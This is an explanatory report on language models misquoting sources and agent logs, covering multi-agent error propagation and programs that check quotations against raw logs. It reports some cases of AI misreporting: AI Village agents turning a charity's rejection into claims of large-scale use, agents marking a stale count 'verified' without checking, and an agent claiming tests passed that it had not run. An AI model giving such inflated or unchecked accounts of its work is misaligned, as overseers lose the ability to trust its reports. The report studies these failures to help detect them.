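De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, argues that the Copilot result reflects a poor experiment. De Paoli used a different model and method to reanalyse one of the five datasets, which contained interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. The reanalysis produced 273 quotations. De Paoli checked 21 of them and traced all 21 to the data.

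| | Jowsey and colleagues | De Paoli |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product | Copilot's chat product, September 2024 | GPT-4o, called from a program, December 2025 |
| Input | The whole dataset at once | One interview at a time |
| Task | A complete thematic analysis in 800 words | Short labels for one interview, each with a quotation |
| Shortened quotations | Not a separate category | Counted as found |
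| Result on the shared dataset | 7 of 8 fabricated, 1 modified | 21 of 21 traced, 4 of them shortened |

Four of the 21 successes may be spliced quotations, with words removed and nothing to mark the gap. De Paoli describes these four as shortened with an ellipsis, and prints one quotation to illustrate the practice. In the original, a practitioner says "there's never any childcare or school holidays or whatever" and, a few words later, "we need to be able to provide". The model's version reads "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", with no ellipsis. If all four are like this, 17 of the 21 (81%) were verbatim.

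The sample is also small. A method that misquoted 13% of the time would still show no failures in about one in twenty random samples of 21. De Paoli puts the margin of error at 20 percentage points.

But the matching rule can't explain the disagreement. Even if all four shortened quotations count as failures, De Paoli's failure rate is 19%, compared with 100% for Copilot on the same dataset. Jowsey and colleagues' rule was also not especially strict, since it had a separate category for quotations that kept the message but changed some words.

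The effects of the other differences are harder to separate because De Paoli changed the model, the product, the prompt and the amount of input all at once. Jowsey and colleagues used the same product and prompt for all five datasets, yet the fabrication rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Either something about the datasets affected the rate or the variation was chance, which is possible because only one report per dataset was assessed.

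Input length is the most plausible explanation. Copilot quoted mostly from the first two or three pages, a problem that De Paoli's method avoids by giving the model one interview at a time. But nobody has tested Copilot on single interviews, or GPT-4o on the whole dataset with the original prompt, so this is unproven.

De Paoli's comparison also shows that human researchers tidy quotations. The published article quoted the same remark about childcare, but cut it short, added a comma and removed an ellipsis that was in the transcript. The size of the gap between people and models therefore depends partly on how much tidying a checker accepts.

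*Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project, which used GPT-4o to analyse 167 interviews about diabetes care, totalling about 1.3 million words. A search program selected relevant excerpts, and the model then wrote bullet points, each with a supporting quotation. A script checked every quotation against the transcripts. The final output had about 30 bullet points for each of 19 topics at each of 12 clinics, or roughly 6,800 quotations. The paper doesn't report how many quotations failed the check, a figure that would have helped show how often model quotations match their sources.

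Ronaghi and colleagues say that requiring a quotation for every statement reduced invented content, though they give no figures. Usman found that some models invent a quotation when a form demands one, but those forms asked for evidence that did not exist, while Ronaghi and colleagues supplied excerpts to quote from. Their model still often wrote summaries that its quotations didn't support, by applying a genuine remark from one interview to the whole clinic.

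### References written from memory

Other studies measure whether models invent sources rather than quotations. This is a different test because the model has no text to copy from, though the resulting rates are often cited as evidence about fabrication in general.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that 55.4% of responses contained at least one reference to a paper that does not exist. The rate for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time, so its rate among the responses in which it did answer was closer to 20%. A model's fabrication rate can fall simply because it declines more often, as would a subagent's if it left more quotations blank.

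The newest models can do far better on some material. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, checked whether the sections of law that models cited from memory exist. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. However, a model can cite a real section and still misquote it, or cite one that doesn't support the answer. The two studies also tested different models on different subjects, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

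### What this means for agent logs

No published study appears to have measured how often subagents misquote agent logs. Studies that use models to read logs have checked other things.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs and record where each error began. Every record had to cite a specific step or line, and a program confirmed that the records followed the required format. For 88 of the runs, the researchers also compared Claude's answers with human labels of the decisive mistake. Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the human label in 37 of these runs. This may not be a disagreement, because an error can begin before the step that decides the outcome. None of these checks tested whether Claude quoted the logs accurately.

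*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the arrangement described here. Its orchestrator sends some subagents to suggest patterns from a sample of logs and others to test each pattern against every log. Each finding states how common the pattern is and lists the identifiers of logs that show it. A program can confirm that a listed log exists, but this doesn't show that the log contains a particular sentence. Manglik and colleagues also noticed that their subagents cited fewer nonexistent logs when the identifiers were short, which fits the evidence that models miscopy long random strings.

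The results from guidelines, articles and interviews apply only partly to logs. They show that a large recent model can usually copy a short passage correctly when the passage is in its context. That ability should carry over to logs, as should the difference between large and small models, which matters if an orchestrator delegates the reading to a cheaper model.

The clinical error rates probably don't apply to subagents. The clinical models read a few sections of edited prose and wrote two or three sentences. A subagent reads longer, more repetitive text, and may no longer have all of it in context when it writes the report. Both conditions should make misquotation more common, so the clinical results are better treated as a rough upper limit on subagents' accuracy.

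Even a low error rate can leave misquotations in a long report. If the subagent in the constructed example had quoted one sentence from each of the 61 logs it flagged, about 19 of the quotations would fail the wording check at Claude Haiku 4.5's rate in the clinical test. If 99% of quotations were verbatim and errors were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one failure among the 61. Neither calculation allows for the seven wrongly flagged logs, which contain nothing to quote. In the clinical test, each question was written from a passage that answered it, so there was always something to quote.

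## What is lost when a subagent reports to an orchestrator

The orchestrator usually writes the final report from a subagent's message without opening the logs, so any misquotation in the message can end up in the report. The orchestrator can also add new misquotations, because it is quoting logs it has not read.

### From log 137 to the final report

A subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return only 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's engineering advice. In the constructed example, a 2,000-token message about 61 flagged logs would allow about 33 tokens, or roughly 25 words, per log. That is enough for one sentence on each log, but not enough to quote the agent, give the quotation's location and state any reservations about it.

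In that example the subagent made up the quotation from log 137. The same sentence could also develop gradually, as in this invented sequence.

| Stage | Text | What this stage loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log 137, message 212 | "Pretty sure I ran the suite and it was green. Should be fine to merge." | |
| Subagent's notes | Log 137, message 212: claims full test run, all passed, safe to merge. Tool calls not checked. | The wording, including "pretty sure" and "should" |
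| Subagent's message | In log 137, for example, the agent said it had run the full test suite, that all tests passed and that the change was safe to merge. | The message number and the note about tool calls |
| Final report | The agent in log 137 wrote, "I ran the full test suite and all tests pass, so the change is safe to merge." | Any sign that this is a paraphrase |

The subagent's message contains no quotations, so checking it for false ones would find nothing wrong. The orchestrator adds the quotation marks when it needs an example in the agent's own words, changing "the agent said it had run" to "I ran". Without the log, the orchestrator can't tell which words in the message came from the agent. How often orchestrators turn paraphrases into quotations is unknown.

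Losing the note about tool calls damages the finding more than losing the wording, because only the tool calls show whether the tests ran. Similarly, if the subagent had opened only 180 logs and written "61 of 200", the orchestrator could not tell that the subagent had skipped 20.

Details also get lost when an orchestrator instructs a subagent. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, an orchestrator delegated the coding to a subagent. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required field name but never passed it on. The true rate may be higher, because the benchmark counted details that arrived too late as coding errors. An orchestrator that delegates log reading might likewise fail to pass on that only runs of the full test suite count, so the subagent's total could include partial runs.

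### Tracing an error to one agent

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the agent that introduced an error and applies it to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, three open-source systems that search the web and write cited reports. In each system, a searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher subagent writes notes, and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which writes a draft for the orchestrator to edit.

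The method compares each sentence with the text that its author received, rather than with the original web pages. An agent that accurately repeats a false note therefore passes, and the fault lies with whichever agent wrote the note. An LLM judge tests each sentence in five steps:

1. The judge copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
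2. The judge identifies the citations that belong to each passage.
3. The method discards passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
4. The judge identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
5. The method keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these are not enough to support it, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

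The judge could misquote too, so a program rejects any passage that does not appear word for word in the input and reruns the judge. Extracts copied directly from a web page get a simpler test of whether the whole page supports them.

Hirsch and colleagues trace an error in a final report by starting with a sentence that its cited pages don't support. They test the orchestrator first. If its sentence passes, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and test that agent. They continue until they find an error or reach a web page.

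The table shows the share of each agent's sampled output that contained a mistake, across 20 research questions.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | no such agent | 61.6% | no such agent |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

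Agents that worked on a single page made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's search summaries, which combine all the pages found for a query, had far more errors than the single-page summaries in the other two systems. In AI-Q's research notes, about 56% of the sampled sentences went beyond what the researcher had received. These hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes in the notes.

The agents differ in their models as well as their roles. AI-Q's researcher ran on Nemotron Nano 30B, a small model, and its orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2. TrajectoryKit used one small model throughout, and its orchestrator was its worst agent. The table therefore can't show that taking notes is harder than writing the final report. But AI-Q's arrangement, in which a cheap model reads and reports to an expensive one, is a natural choice for anyone with hundreds of logs.

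The citations in AI-Q's final reports supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher. The researcher's true share could be larger, because the tracing starts with the final report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error counts as the orchestrator's.

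About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the internal identifiers of its notes, which readers can't look up. The method's label matched the human label for 38 of 50 sentences, so its label for any single sentence is less reliable than the large differences between agents.

Some errors began early and passed through every later agent. In one AI-Q run, a search summary included the claim that a US Space Force office would put tracking data into shared databases, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim in its note and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator summarised the note accurately and kept the links, so readers saw a false claim with citations to real articles.

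In another run, the research subagent invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands. The orchestrator reduced it to a vague phrase about scheduled limits, removing the details that a reader could have looked up. In both runs, the sentence in the final report was consistent with the subagent's message, so comparing the two would have found no error.

### How doubt turns into fact

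*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents pass on their decisions without the uncertainty behind them. A subagent that could barely decide whether to flag a log sends the same "yes" as one that was certain. In the paper's tests, models that received an uncertainty signal along with another model's output were less overconfident about that output. Shi and colleagues would prefer to pass on part of the first model's internal state, because a single score can't convey why the model was unsure. Users of commercial models usually don't have access to that state.

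The AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents work together on open-ended goals, provides examples from outside the laboratory. After 40 actions, an agent chooses what to add to its memory file, and summarises the file when it gets too long. Its next session starts from the summary. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents often catch their own mistakes within a session by checking their action logs. But after several summaries, only the conclusion remains, and the agent treats it as settled.

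In one case, the agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, then offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful and cited it in later messages. Eventually they told other prospects that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people, and that the charity had highlighted the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.

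Kozobarich observed the project from outside and ran no controlled comparison. The agents were also trying to promote their tool, so compression may not have been the main cause of the error. But anyone who checked the later messages against the agents' memory would have found Heifer's supposed support recorded there, and would have needed the original email to discover the error.

### A count that nobody had checked

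Numbers can go wrong in the same way. In an undated report, Failure-First, a small AI safety project, describes a shared file of statistics that its agents maintained. The file listed 17,311 test results as graded by a language model and 220 as still ungraded. When a person queried the database, they found 10,944 graded and 6,342 ungraded.

The total is 17,531 in the file and 17,286 in the database, a difference of 1.4%. Someone who checked only the total would have been falsely reassured about the graded count, which was 58% too high.

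By the project's account, agents copied the number from session to session and updated its "last verified" date without querying the database. At least once, an agent checked the file against a second document that took its figures from that file, so the match did not confirm the number. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent told to check whether work is good, with no further criteria, approves it.

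This is one project's account of its own mistake, and the project could not identify the session in which the number originated. An agent may have invented 17,311, run a faulty query or copied a figure that meant something else. The recount gives stronger evidence that the number was wrong than the report gives for why it was wrong. The mistake differs from the counting errors in the constructed example because agents presented an old number as a fresh count, whereas the subagent in that example had judged every log.

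### Summaries of summaries

A final report may summarise notes that were already summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect of repeated summarising with 56 small text games whose rules the models had to work out. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its full history. In another, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. After eight plays, a chain had progressed about as far as a single agent had after two and a half to four.

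Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of all earlier games, while the next player still received only 300 characters. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. For the two stronger models, most of the loss therefore came from basing notes on earlier notes rather than from the length limit.

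Errors also tended to persist. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol misstated a rule, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Repeated summarising is probably even worse for exact wording, because an agent in these games can rediscover a lost rule by playing, but an orchestrator can't reconstruct a lost quotation from a summary.

### Remedies and their costs

The citation agent in Anthropic's research system has the documents, so it can recover where a claim came from. But its task is to place citations, not to correct wording, and a citation beside a paraphrase in quotation marks could lead readers to think the quotation had been checked.

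For some kinds of output, Anthropic recommends bypassing the lead agent to avoid a "game of telephone". The subagent saves its work to a file and sends back only a reference to it. This stops the lead agent from rewriting the work and saves the tokens needed to copy it through the conversation. But a quotation that was wrong when the subagent saved it stays wrong. Failure-First's agents also had a shared file, which helped spread the wrong count.

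**Passing excerpts with their locations.** Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from source pages instead of the notes that cited them. Over 50 questions, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Citation precision, which measures whether the citations are relevant, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The quality of the reports barely changed.

Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the first figure by almost as much, to 69.6%, and precision to 91.0%. That instruction adds almost no overhead. However, the standard errors on the support figures are three to four percentage points, so gains of five points may be partly due to chance.

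A subagent reporting on logs can send the passage itself with its log and message number, ideally copied by a program. The orchestrator would then have the original words and not need to reconstruct them from a paraphrase.

**Keeping a "not checked" label.** Labeling a claim "not checked" takes only a few tokens, but asking a model to do it may not be enough. Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to mark which rules it had verified and to record what it could not explain. With notes of up to 1,500 characters, later players scored 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.83 after the ordinary request. The test measured success in the games, so it doesn't show whether the labels would help someone check a report.

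Separate fields may work better than a remark in the text for reporting skipped logs. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that summaries often still mentioned a missing approval but no longer treated it as a reason to stop. They fixed this by restoring explicit status fields. A program could fill in such a field by comparing the logs assigned to the subagent with those it opened, so the subagent would not have to report the skipped logs itself.

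A "verified" label needs the same care, as the wrong count shows. Failure-First proposes that agents record the query behind each figure and that the label expire after a set time. *Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, a chapter in a guide to Claude Code, recommends writing "the agent reports all tests pass" until someone has confirmed the result. In the chapter's example, an agent reports 17 uses of a function, but a text search finds 23.

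Liu's results favour letting the orchestrator reopen the source, since access to the full record helped where different instructions did not. The overhead depends on how much the orchestrator has to read. KC and Budathoki (*Handoff Debt*, 2026) measured this overhead for coding agents that took over interrupted work. They stopped an agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and gave its successor the project files and one of four kinds of background information.

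| What the successor received | Median first prompt (characters) | Total prompt tokens, Qwen | Total prompt tokens, Gemma | Total prompt tokens, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 1.63 million | 738,000 | 3.94 million |
| Files and full log | 87,000 | 811,000 | 300,000 | 1.66 million |
| Files and summary | 9,800 | 602,000 | 319,000 | 2.30 million |
| Files and structured notes | 10,000 | 660,000 | 317,000 | 2.30 million |

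The full log made the first prompt about nine times as long as a summary did. Yet two of the three successors used fewer tokens overall with the full log, because they needed fewer steps to work out what had happened. Compared with files alone, the full log cut the median number of steps by 57% to 59%, and the two kinds of notes cut it by 20% to 46%. KC and Budathoki didn't treat steps as a measure of clock time.

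Those successors each inherited one log, whereas the orchestrator in the constructed example would have 200. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) formally models the trade-off between keeping a growing context and summarizing it. A growing context can make each step more likely to fail, while a summary loses information, though a longer one may lose less.

The orchestrator can recheck logs using far fewer tokens if the subagent reports where in each log to look. If each of the 61 flagged logs contained 10,000 words, rereading them would take about 800,000 tokens. If the subagent had supplied message numbers and each message ran to 100 words, the orchestrator could reread the 61 messages for about 8,000 tokens.

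Agents that have access to a record may not use it. The AI Village agents can now search their project's history, but Kozobarich finds that it has not become part of their working memory. If a program opened the cited message before accepting a quotation, the check would not depend on the orchestrator choosing to look.

If the logs fit in one context window, a single agent may be able to do the work without a hand-off. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* observes that developers often use several agents where one would do better. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, but only roughly a quarter as many as a multi-agent system. A single agent can be slower, since running subagents and their tool calls in parallel cut Anthropic's research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

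## Searching the raw log for the quoted words

A program can check the final report's quotations by searching the raw log for the same words, whichever agent writes the report. The search needs no language model and gives the same answer every time. The hard part is choosing the matching rule. A very strict rule rejects a genuine quotation because of a stray line break, while a loose one accepts a quotation that is missing the word "not".

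### The search, step by step

The program collects every quotation in the report, along with the log, message and speaker cited for it. For each quotation, it tries three kinds of match, from strictest to most tolerant, and stops at the first that succeeds.

```
for each quotation q in the report:
    log = load_raw_log(q.log_id)
    if log is missing:
        mark q "cannot check" and go to the next quotation

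    hits = messages in log that contain q.text
    result = "exact"

    if hits is empty:
        hits = messages where clean(message) contains clean(q.text)
        result = "normalised"

    if hits is empty and q.text contains an ellipsis:
        parts = clean(q.text) split at each ellipsis
        hits = messages where clean(message) contains all parts in order
        result = "elided"

    if hits is empty:
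        mark q "not found" and list the closest passages
    else if no hit has the claimed message number and speaker:
        mark q "wrong place or speaker"
    else:
        mark q with result
```

The function `clean` removes harmless differences, such as spacing and quotation-mark style. The program searches for the whole quotation before splitting it at any ellipsis, because the speaker's own words may contain one.

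If a quotation leaves out text, its parts must all come from one message, in their original order. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a set of legal questions built from Canadian statutes, used a looser rule. The model that answered the questions often quoted the opening words of a provision and one subparagraph but left out the text between them. Lawyers accept such quotations, but a plain search would have classed them as fabricated. *GRACE* therefore accepted a quotation if every fragment occurred somewhere in the statute. In an agent log, that rule would accept a quotation spliced from two messages written an hour apart.

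Even the stricter rule accepts "I've rewritten the parser … the tests should pass", the spliced quotation from the first section, because both halves appear in the message in that order. The program should print the omitted words so a reviewer can see that the cut removed "I haven't run the test suite yet". Very short fragments are also a weak point, because a word like "the" occurs in almost any message. Zhang and colleagues ignored fragments of fewer than ten characters in their clinical test, but doing so would leave an invented "not" between two ellipses unchecked.

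The final step confirms that the quoted words come from the cited message and speaker. A common sentence such as "All tests pass" may occur in dozens of logs, so finding it somewhere proves little. If the sentence occurs only in a tool's output, the agent did not say it. The program also needs a list of any messages that the surrounding software inserted under the label "User", as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's study.

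Even a match in the right place doesn't show that the quotation supports the claim, since a search for "all tests pass" also matches "I can't confirm that all tests pass".

### Why the search needs the raw log

A subagent's notes and extracts may contain the same invented words as its report, so finding a quotation there doesn't show that it is real. The subagent's transcript is the worst place to search, because it includes the final message and therefore every quotation in that message, real or invented.

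*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes a large system with this limitation. One language model wrote an encyclopedia entry for each of about 410,000 tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. A second model extracted traits from the entries, such as toxicity, and quoted the words that justified each value. A program then searched the entry for the quotation. It rejected 1,025,226 values, about 15% of those the second model proposed.

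Wang points out that this search checks only whether the second model copied the first accurately. If the first model had wrongly described a poisonous plant as harmless, the second could quote the error exactly and pass. Searching a subagent's extracts has the same limitation, because it doesn't check the extracts against the original record.

The log must also be the version that the subagent read. It may have grown since then if the agent was still running, or someone may have edited it to remove private data. A program can detect such changes with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes when the contents change. The 2026 paper *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* describes a system for inferring speakers' emotions that also uses hashes, to confirm that a piece of evidence has not changed since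 an agent posted it to a shared board.

### What causes false alarms

Many logs use JSON, a storage format that puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the text and writes a line break as a backslash and the letter n. A program should convert the log back into ordinary text before searching it. The conversion follows fixed rules, so it can't introduce new wording as a model's extract can.

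| Cause | In the log | In the quotation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped characters | `It printed \"done\"` | It printed "done" | Decode the file first |
| Line breaks | A line break and indentation in mid-sentence | One space | Reduce each run of white space to one space |
| Unicode punctuation | A curly apostrophe or a long dash | A straight apostrophe or a hyphen | Convert the variants to one form |
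| Formatting marks | `**all** tests pass` | all tests pass | Remove the emphasis marks |
| Divided messages | One sentence saved in several pieces | The whole sentence | Join the pieces in order |
| Redaction | `[REDACTED]` | The original name or key | Ask a person to compare them |
| Transcription variants | "United States" | "U.S." | List the closest passages for review |

In Wang's study, the program required an exact match before it stored a quotation, yet a later search found only 90.1% of the 5.4 million stored quotations in the entries. The quotations had not changed in the meantime, so the two searches must have treated the text differently, possibly because of escaped characters.

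Errors in text extracted from PDF files can also prevent a match. In *ResearchQA*, a test of how well models answer questions about scientific papers, Imran and Solanky (2026) found that extraction left hyphens at line ends, spaces inside words and letters fused into single characters. Their program cleans both the quotation and the paper, since cleaning only one would create new mismatches. If the search still fails, it removes all white space from both and tries again.

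With this matcher, between 15.5% and 30.0% of each model's quotations still failed. Some of these failures may be extraction errors that survived the cleaning. A language model graded the same answers for factual accuracy, and all eight models averaged above 4.7 out of 5, so the grades were of little use for detecting the failed quotations.

The required output format can also lead a model to misquote. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that compares a paper's claims with earlier work. The system's prompt requires a verbatim passage with no double quotation marks inside it, because they could break the JSON. To follow the rule about quotation marks, the model has to alter or avoid any passage that contains them.

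Redacting either the log or the quotation can cause a mismatch. The subagent may have read the log before someone replaced a customer's name with a marker, or the orchestrator may have removed the name from the quotation. A program could let the marker match any text, but an invented name or number would then match too.

Speech is harder still to search, because two accurate transcripts can differ. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested telephone agents, which might give an amount as "sixty-five fifty-two" or as "sixty-five dollars and fifty-two cents". The researchers ran 744 checks twice, once with ordinary code and once with a language model. When they reviewed the disagreements, they found the model right in 7 cases and the code right in 8. All the code's errors came from interpreting speech, while the model missed evidence and gave inconsistent verdicts. If a quotation from a recorded call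 is disputed, someone may need to listen to the audio.

Cleaning the text too much can hide real differences between a quotation and the log. Xu and colleagues' program also removes punctuation at the end of a quotation, which is reasonable for statutes but would make "All tests pass?" match "All tests pass." Ignoring capital letters would hide the copying error that turned "IPv" into "Ipv". A program that checks agent logs should keep question marks, minus signs, decimal points, and capitals in code.

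### The script that held back two reports

The Geneva Learning Foundation runs courses in which health professionals write about their own work, and uses language models and ordinary programs to turn their submissions into reports. On 28 July 2026, a script called `verify_quotes` stopped the release of two finished reports about a course on gender in emergencies. The script had compared every quotation with the raw course files, character by character, and found no match for 17. Sadki (2026), in *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes what happened next.

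Staff took an hour to find the causes. Fourteen of the 17 quotations were verbatim, and the script had failed to recognise them for three reasons:

- The reports put the line naming the speaker inside the quotation block, so the script searched for that line as well.
- The course files were in CSV, a table format that doubles every quotation mark inside a cell.
- One participant had typed formatting marks in her own submission.

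The language model that drafted the reports had altered the other three quotations, removing a stray space and rewording a phrase to read more smoothly. Staff restored the original wording, corrected the script and released the reports.

About 82% of the alarms were therefore false. That is a poor rate for a detector but tolerable here, because an hour's work resolved all 17 and the corrections prevent the same false alarms in future. A rule that ignored spacing would have accepted the harmless stray space and still caught the smoothed phrase. Sadki doesn't give the total number of quotations, so we can't tell from this case how often the drafting model misquotes.

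The foundation also added tests to the script. Useful tests include genuine quotations in every awkward format, which the script should accept, and altered quotations, which it should reject. Without tests, errors in a checker are easy to miss. In the veterinary study by Kartáč and colleagues, a search that allowed ellipses accepted 87.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's excerpts, while an exact search accepted 88.5%. The search that allowed ellipses should have accepted everything the exact search did, so it must have missed some exact matches.

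### Why a close match is not enough

When a search finds no match, the program can look for the most similar passage instead. This is fuzzy matching, and it usually relies on edit distance. RapidFuzz, a software library for comparing strings of text, defines this as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. RapidFuzz's *levenshtein_normalized_distance* (2026) divides that number by the length of the longer string, which gives a distance between 0 and 1. Similarity is 1 minus the result:

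similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

Suppose an agent's log contains this sentence, which is 55 characters long:

> I did not run the tests before reporting them as passed

A subagent quotes it as:

> I did run the tests before reporting them as passed

Removing "not " takes four edits (three letters and a space), so the similarity is 1 − 4/55, or 0.93. A program with a threshold of 0.90 will therefore accept a quotation that means the opposite of the text in the log.

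The same program could reject a faithful quotation. If the log breaks the sentence after "tests" and indents the next line by eight spaces, the stored version is 63 characters long and differs from an exact quotation by eight edits, so the similarity is only 0.87. Normalising the whitespace first fixes this case, but no cleaning rule can restore a missing "not".

A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem either. At 0.95, the program would reject this misquotation but accept the same deletion in any quotation of 80 characters or more. The longer a quotation is, the more characters can differ from the log without the program rejecting it. At 0.90, a 180-character quotation can differ by 18 characters.

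The number of changed characters is a poor measure of the change in meaning. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of "The cat sat on a mat", which edit distance and similar measures typically rate as closer to "The mat sat on a cat" than to "My cat sat on a rug". In Czech, adding two letters can negate a verb, as when "Jan chodí do práce" (Jan goes to work) becomes "Jan nechodí do práce" (Jan doesn't go to work).

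The same threshold can also give different results in different tools. In a discussion on GitHub, RapidFuzz's developer explains that the popular function `Levenshtein.ratio` uses a different formula, which counts only insertions and deletions and divides by the combined length of both strings. It gives the sentence without "not" a score of 0.96 instead of 0.93, so with a threshold of 0.95 it would accept a quotation that the other tool would reject.

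Some working systems certify quotations by score. *OpenNovelty* marks a quotation as verified if its score exceeds 0.6. The score depends mainly on how many of the quotation's words match the source, and it halves if the matching pieces are far apart. Eight of the ten words in the misquotation above match the log in an unbroken run, so it would score at least 0.86 if the program treated it as one piece.

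Comparing the meanings of two texts instead of their characters can miss changes that reverse the meaning. Programs often compare meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent texts, and treat two texts as equivalent if their embeddings are similar enough. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check of this kind from a working system, which was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. It caught none of the 56 meaning-breaking rewrites that Frias gave it. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, far above the 0.60 threshold below which the check would raise an alarm.

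The check was least accurate at ranking rewrites that turned "must" into "should" or changed a quantity, and both changes matter in agent logs. Other embedding models separated reversals from paraphrases better, but none of the thresholds Frias tried worked well. The test sets were small, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the results still show that a high embedding score can't certify a quotation. Imran and Solanky rejected embeddings because an invented quotation on the right topic would pass.

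Fuzzy matching is useful for finding passages that a person or a model should read. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) tested ways to locate quotations from the official record of the US Congress in automatic transcripts of the speeches. The wording of the two differs slightly, such as "U.S." for "United States". A fuzzy search first narrowed a transcript of 2,800 sentences to a short extract, and a language model then found the passage in it. Compared with giving the model the whole transcript, this raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points and cut the average cost of a correct answer from 5.5 cents to less than half a cent. For verbatim quotations, McCammon recommends an ordinary search without a model.

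A quotation checker can use fuzzy matching in the same way. It marks the quotation "not found", then shows the closest passages beside it with the differences highlighted. A reviewer who sees the two sentences about the tests together will notice the missing "not" at once.

### How well language models detect misquotations

A language model could do the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested this on legal documents. They define a "verbatim misquote" as a quotation whose exact words do not appear in the cited case, even if the meaning is the same.

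Their dataset has 1,300 excerpts with 1,107 errors, including nonexistent cases and wrong page numbers. They created 167 misquotes by having a model replace one or two words in a genuine quotation with synonyms. In one, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". The tested systems could search legal databases and the web, and had up to 30 steps for each excerpt.

| System | Misquotes found | All errors found | Share of flagged passages that were errors |
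|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.2% | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.3% | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 42.9% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 41.1% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 found almost all the misquotes, but about 59% of the passages it flagged for any kind of error were correct. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the misquotes. The systems did not label the errors they reported, so the false alarms can't be divided by type. The margins of error on the misquote figures range from 6 to 16 percentage points.

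An ordinary search of the right text would catch every one of these synonym swaps, because the altered quotation is not in the source. Much of the models' difficulty was in getting the text and using it properly. About a fifth of the court opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 spent over a third of its steps searching opinions it had already opened, compared with 15% for Qwen3-8B, the weakest system.

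Repeating a successful search could also do harm. In 8.2% of its runs, GPT-5 found a match and then searched the same opinion again with slightly different words. When the second search failed, the model sometimes became less confident in the first match. A program that records the first match avoids this.

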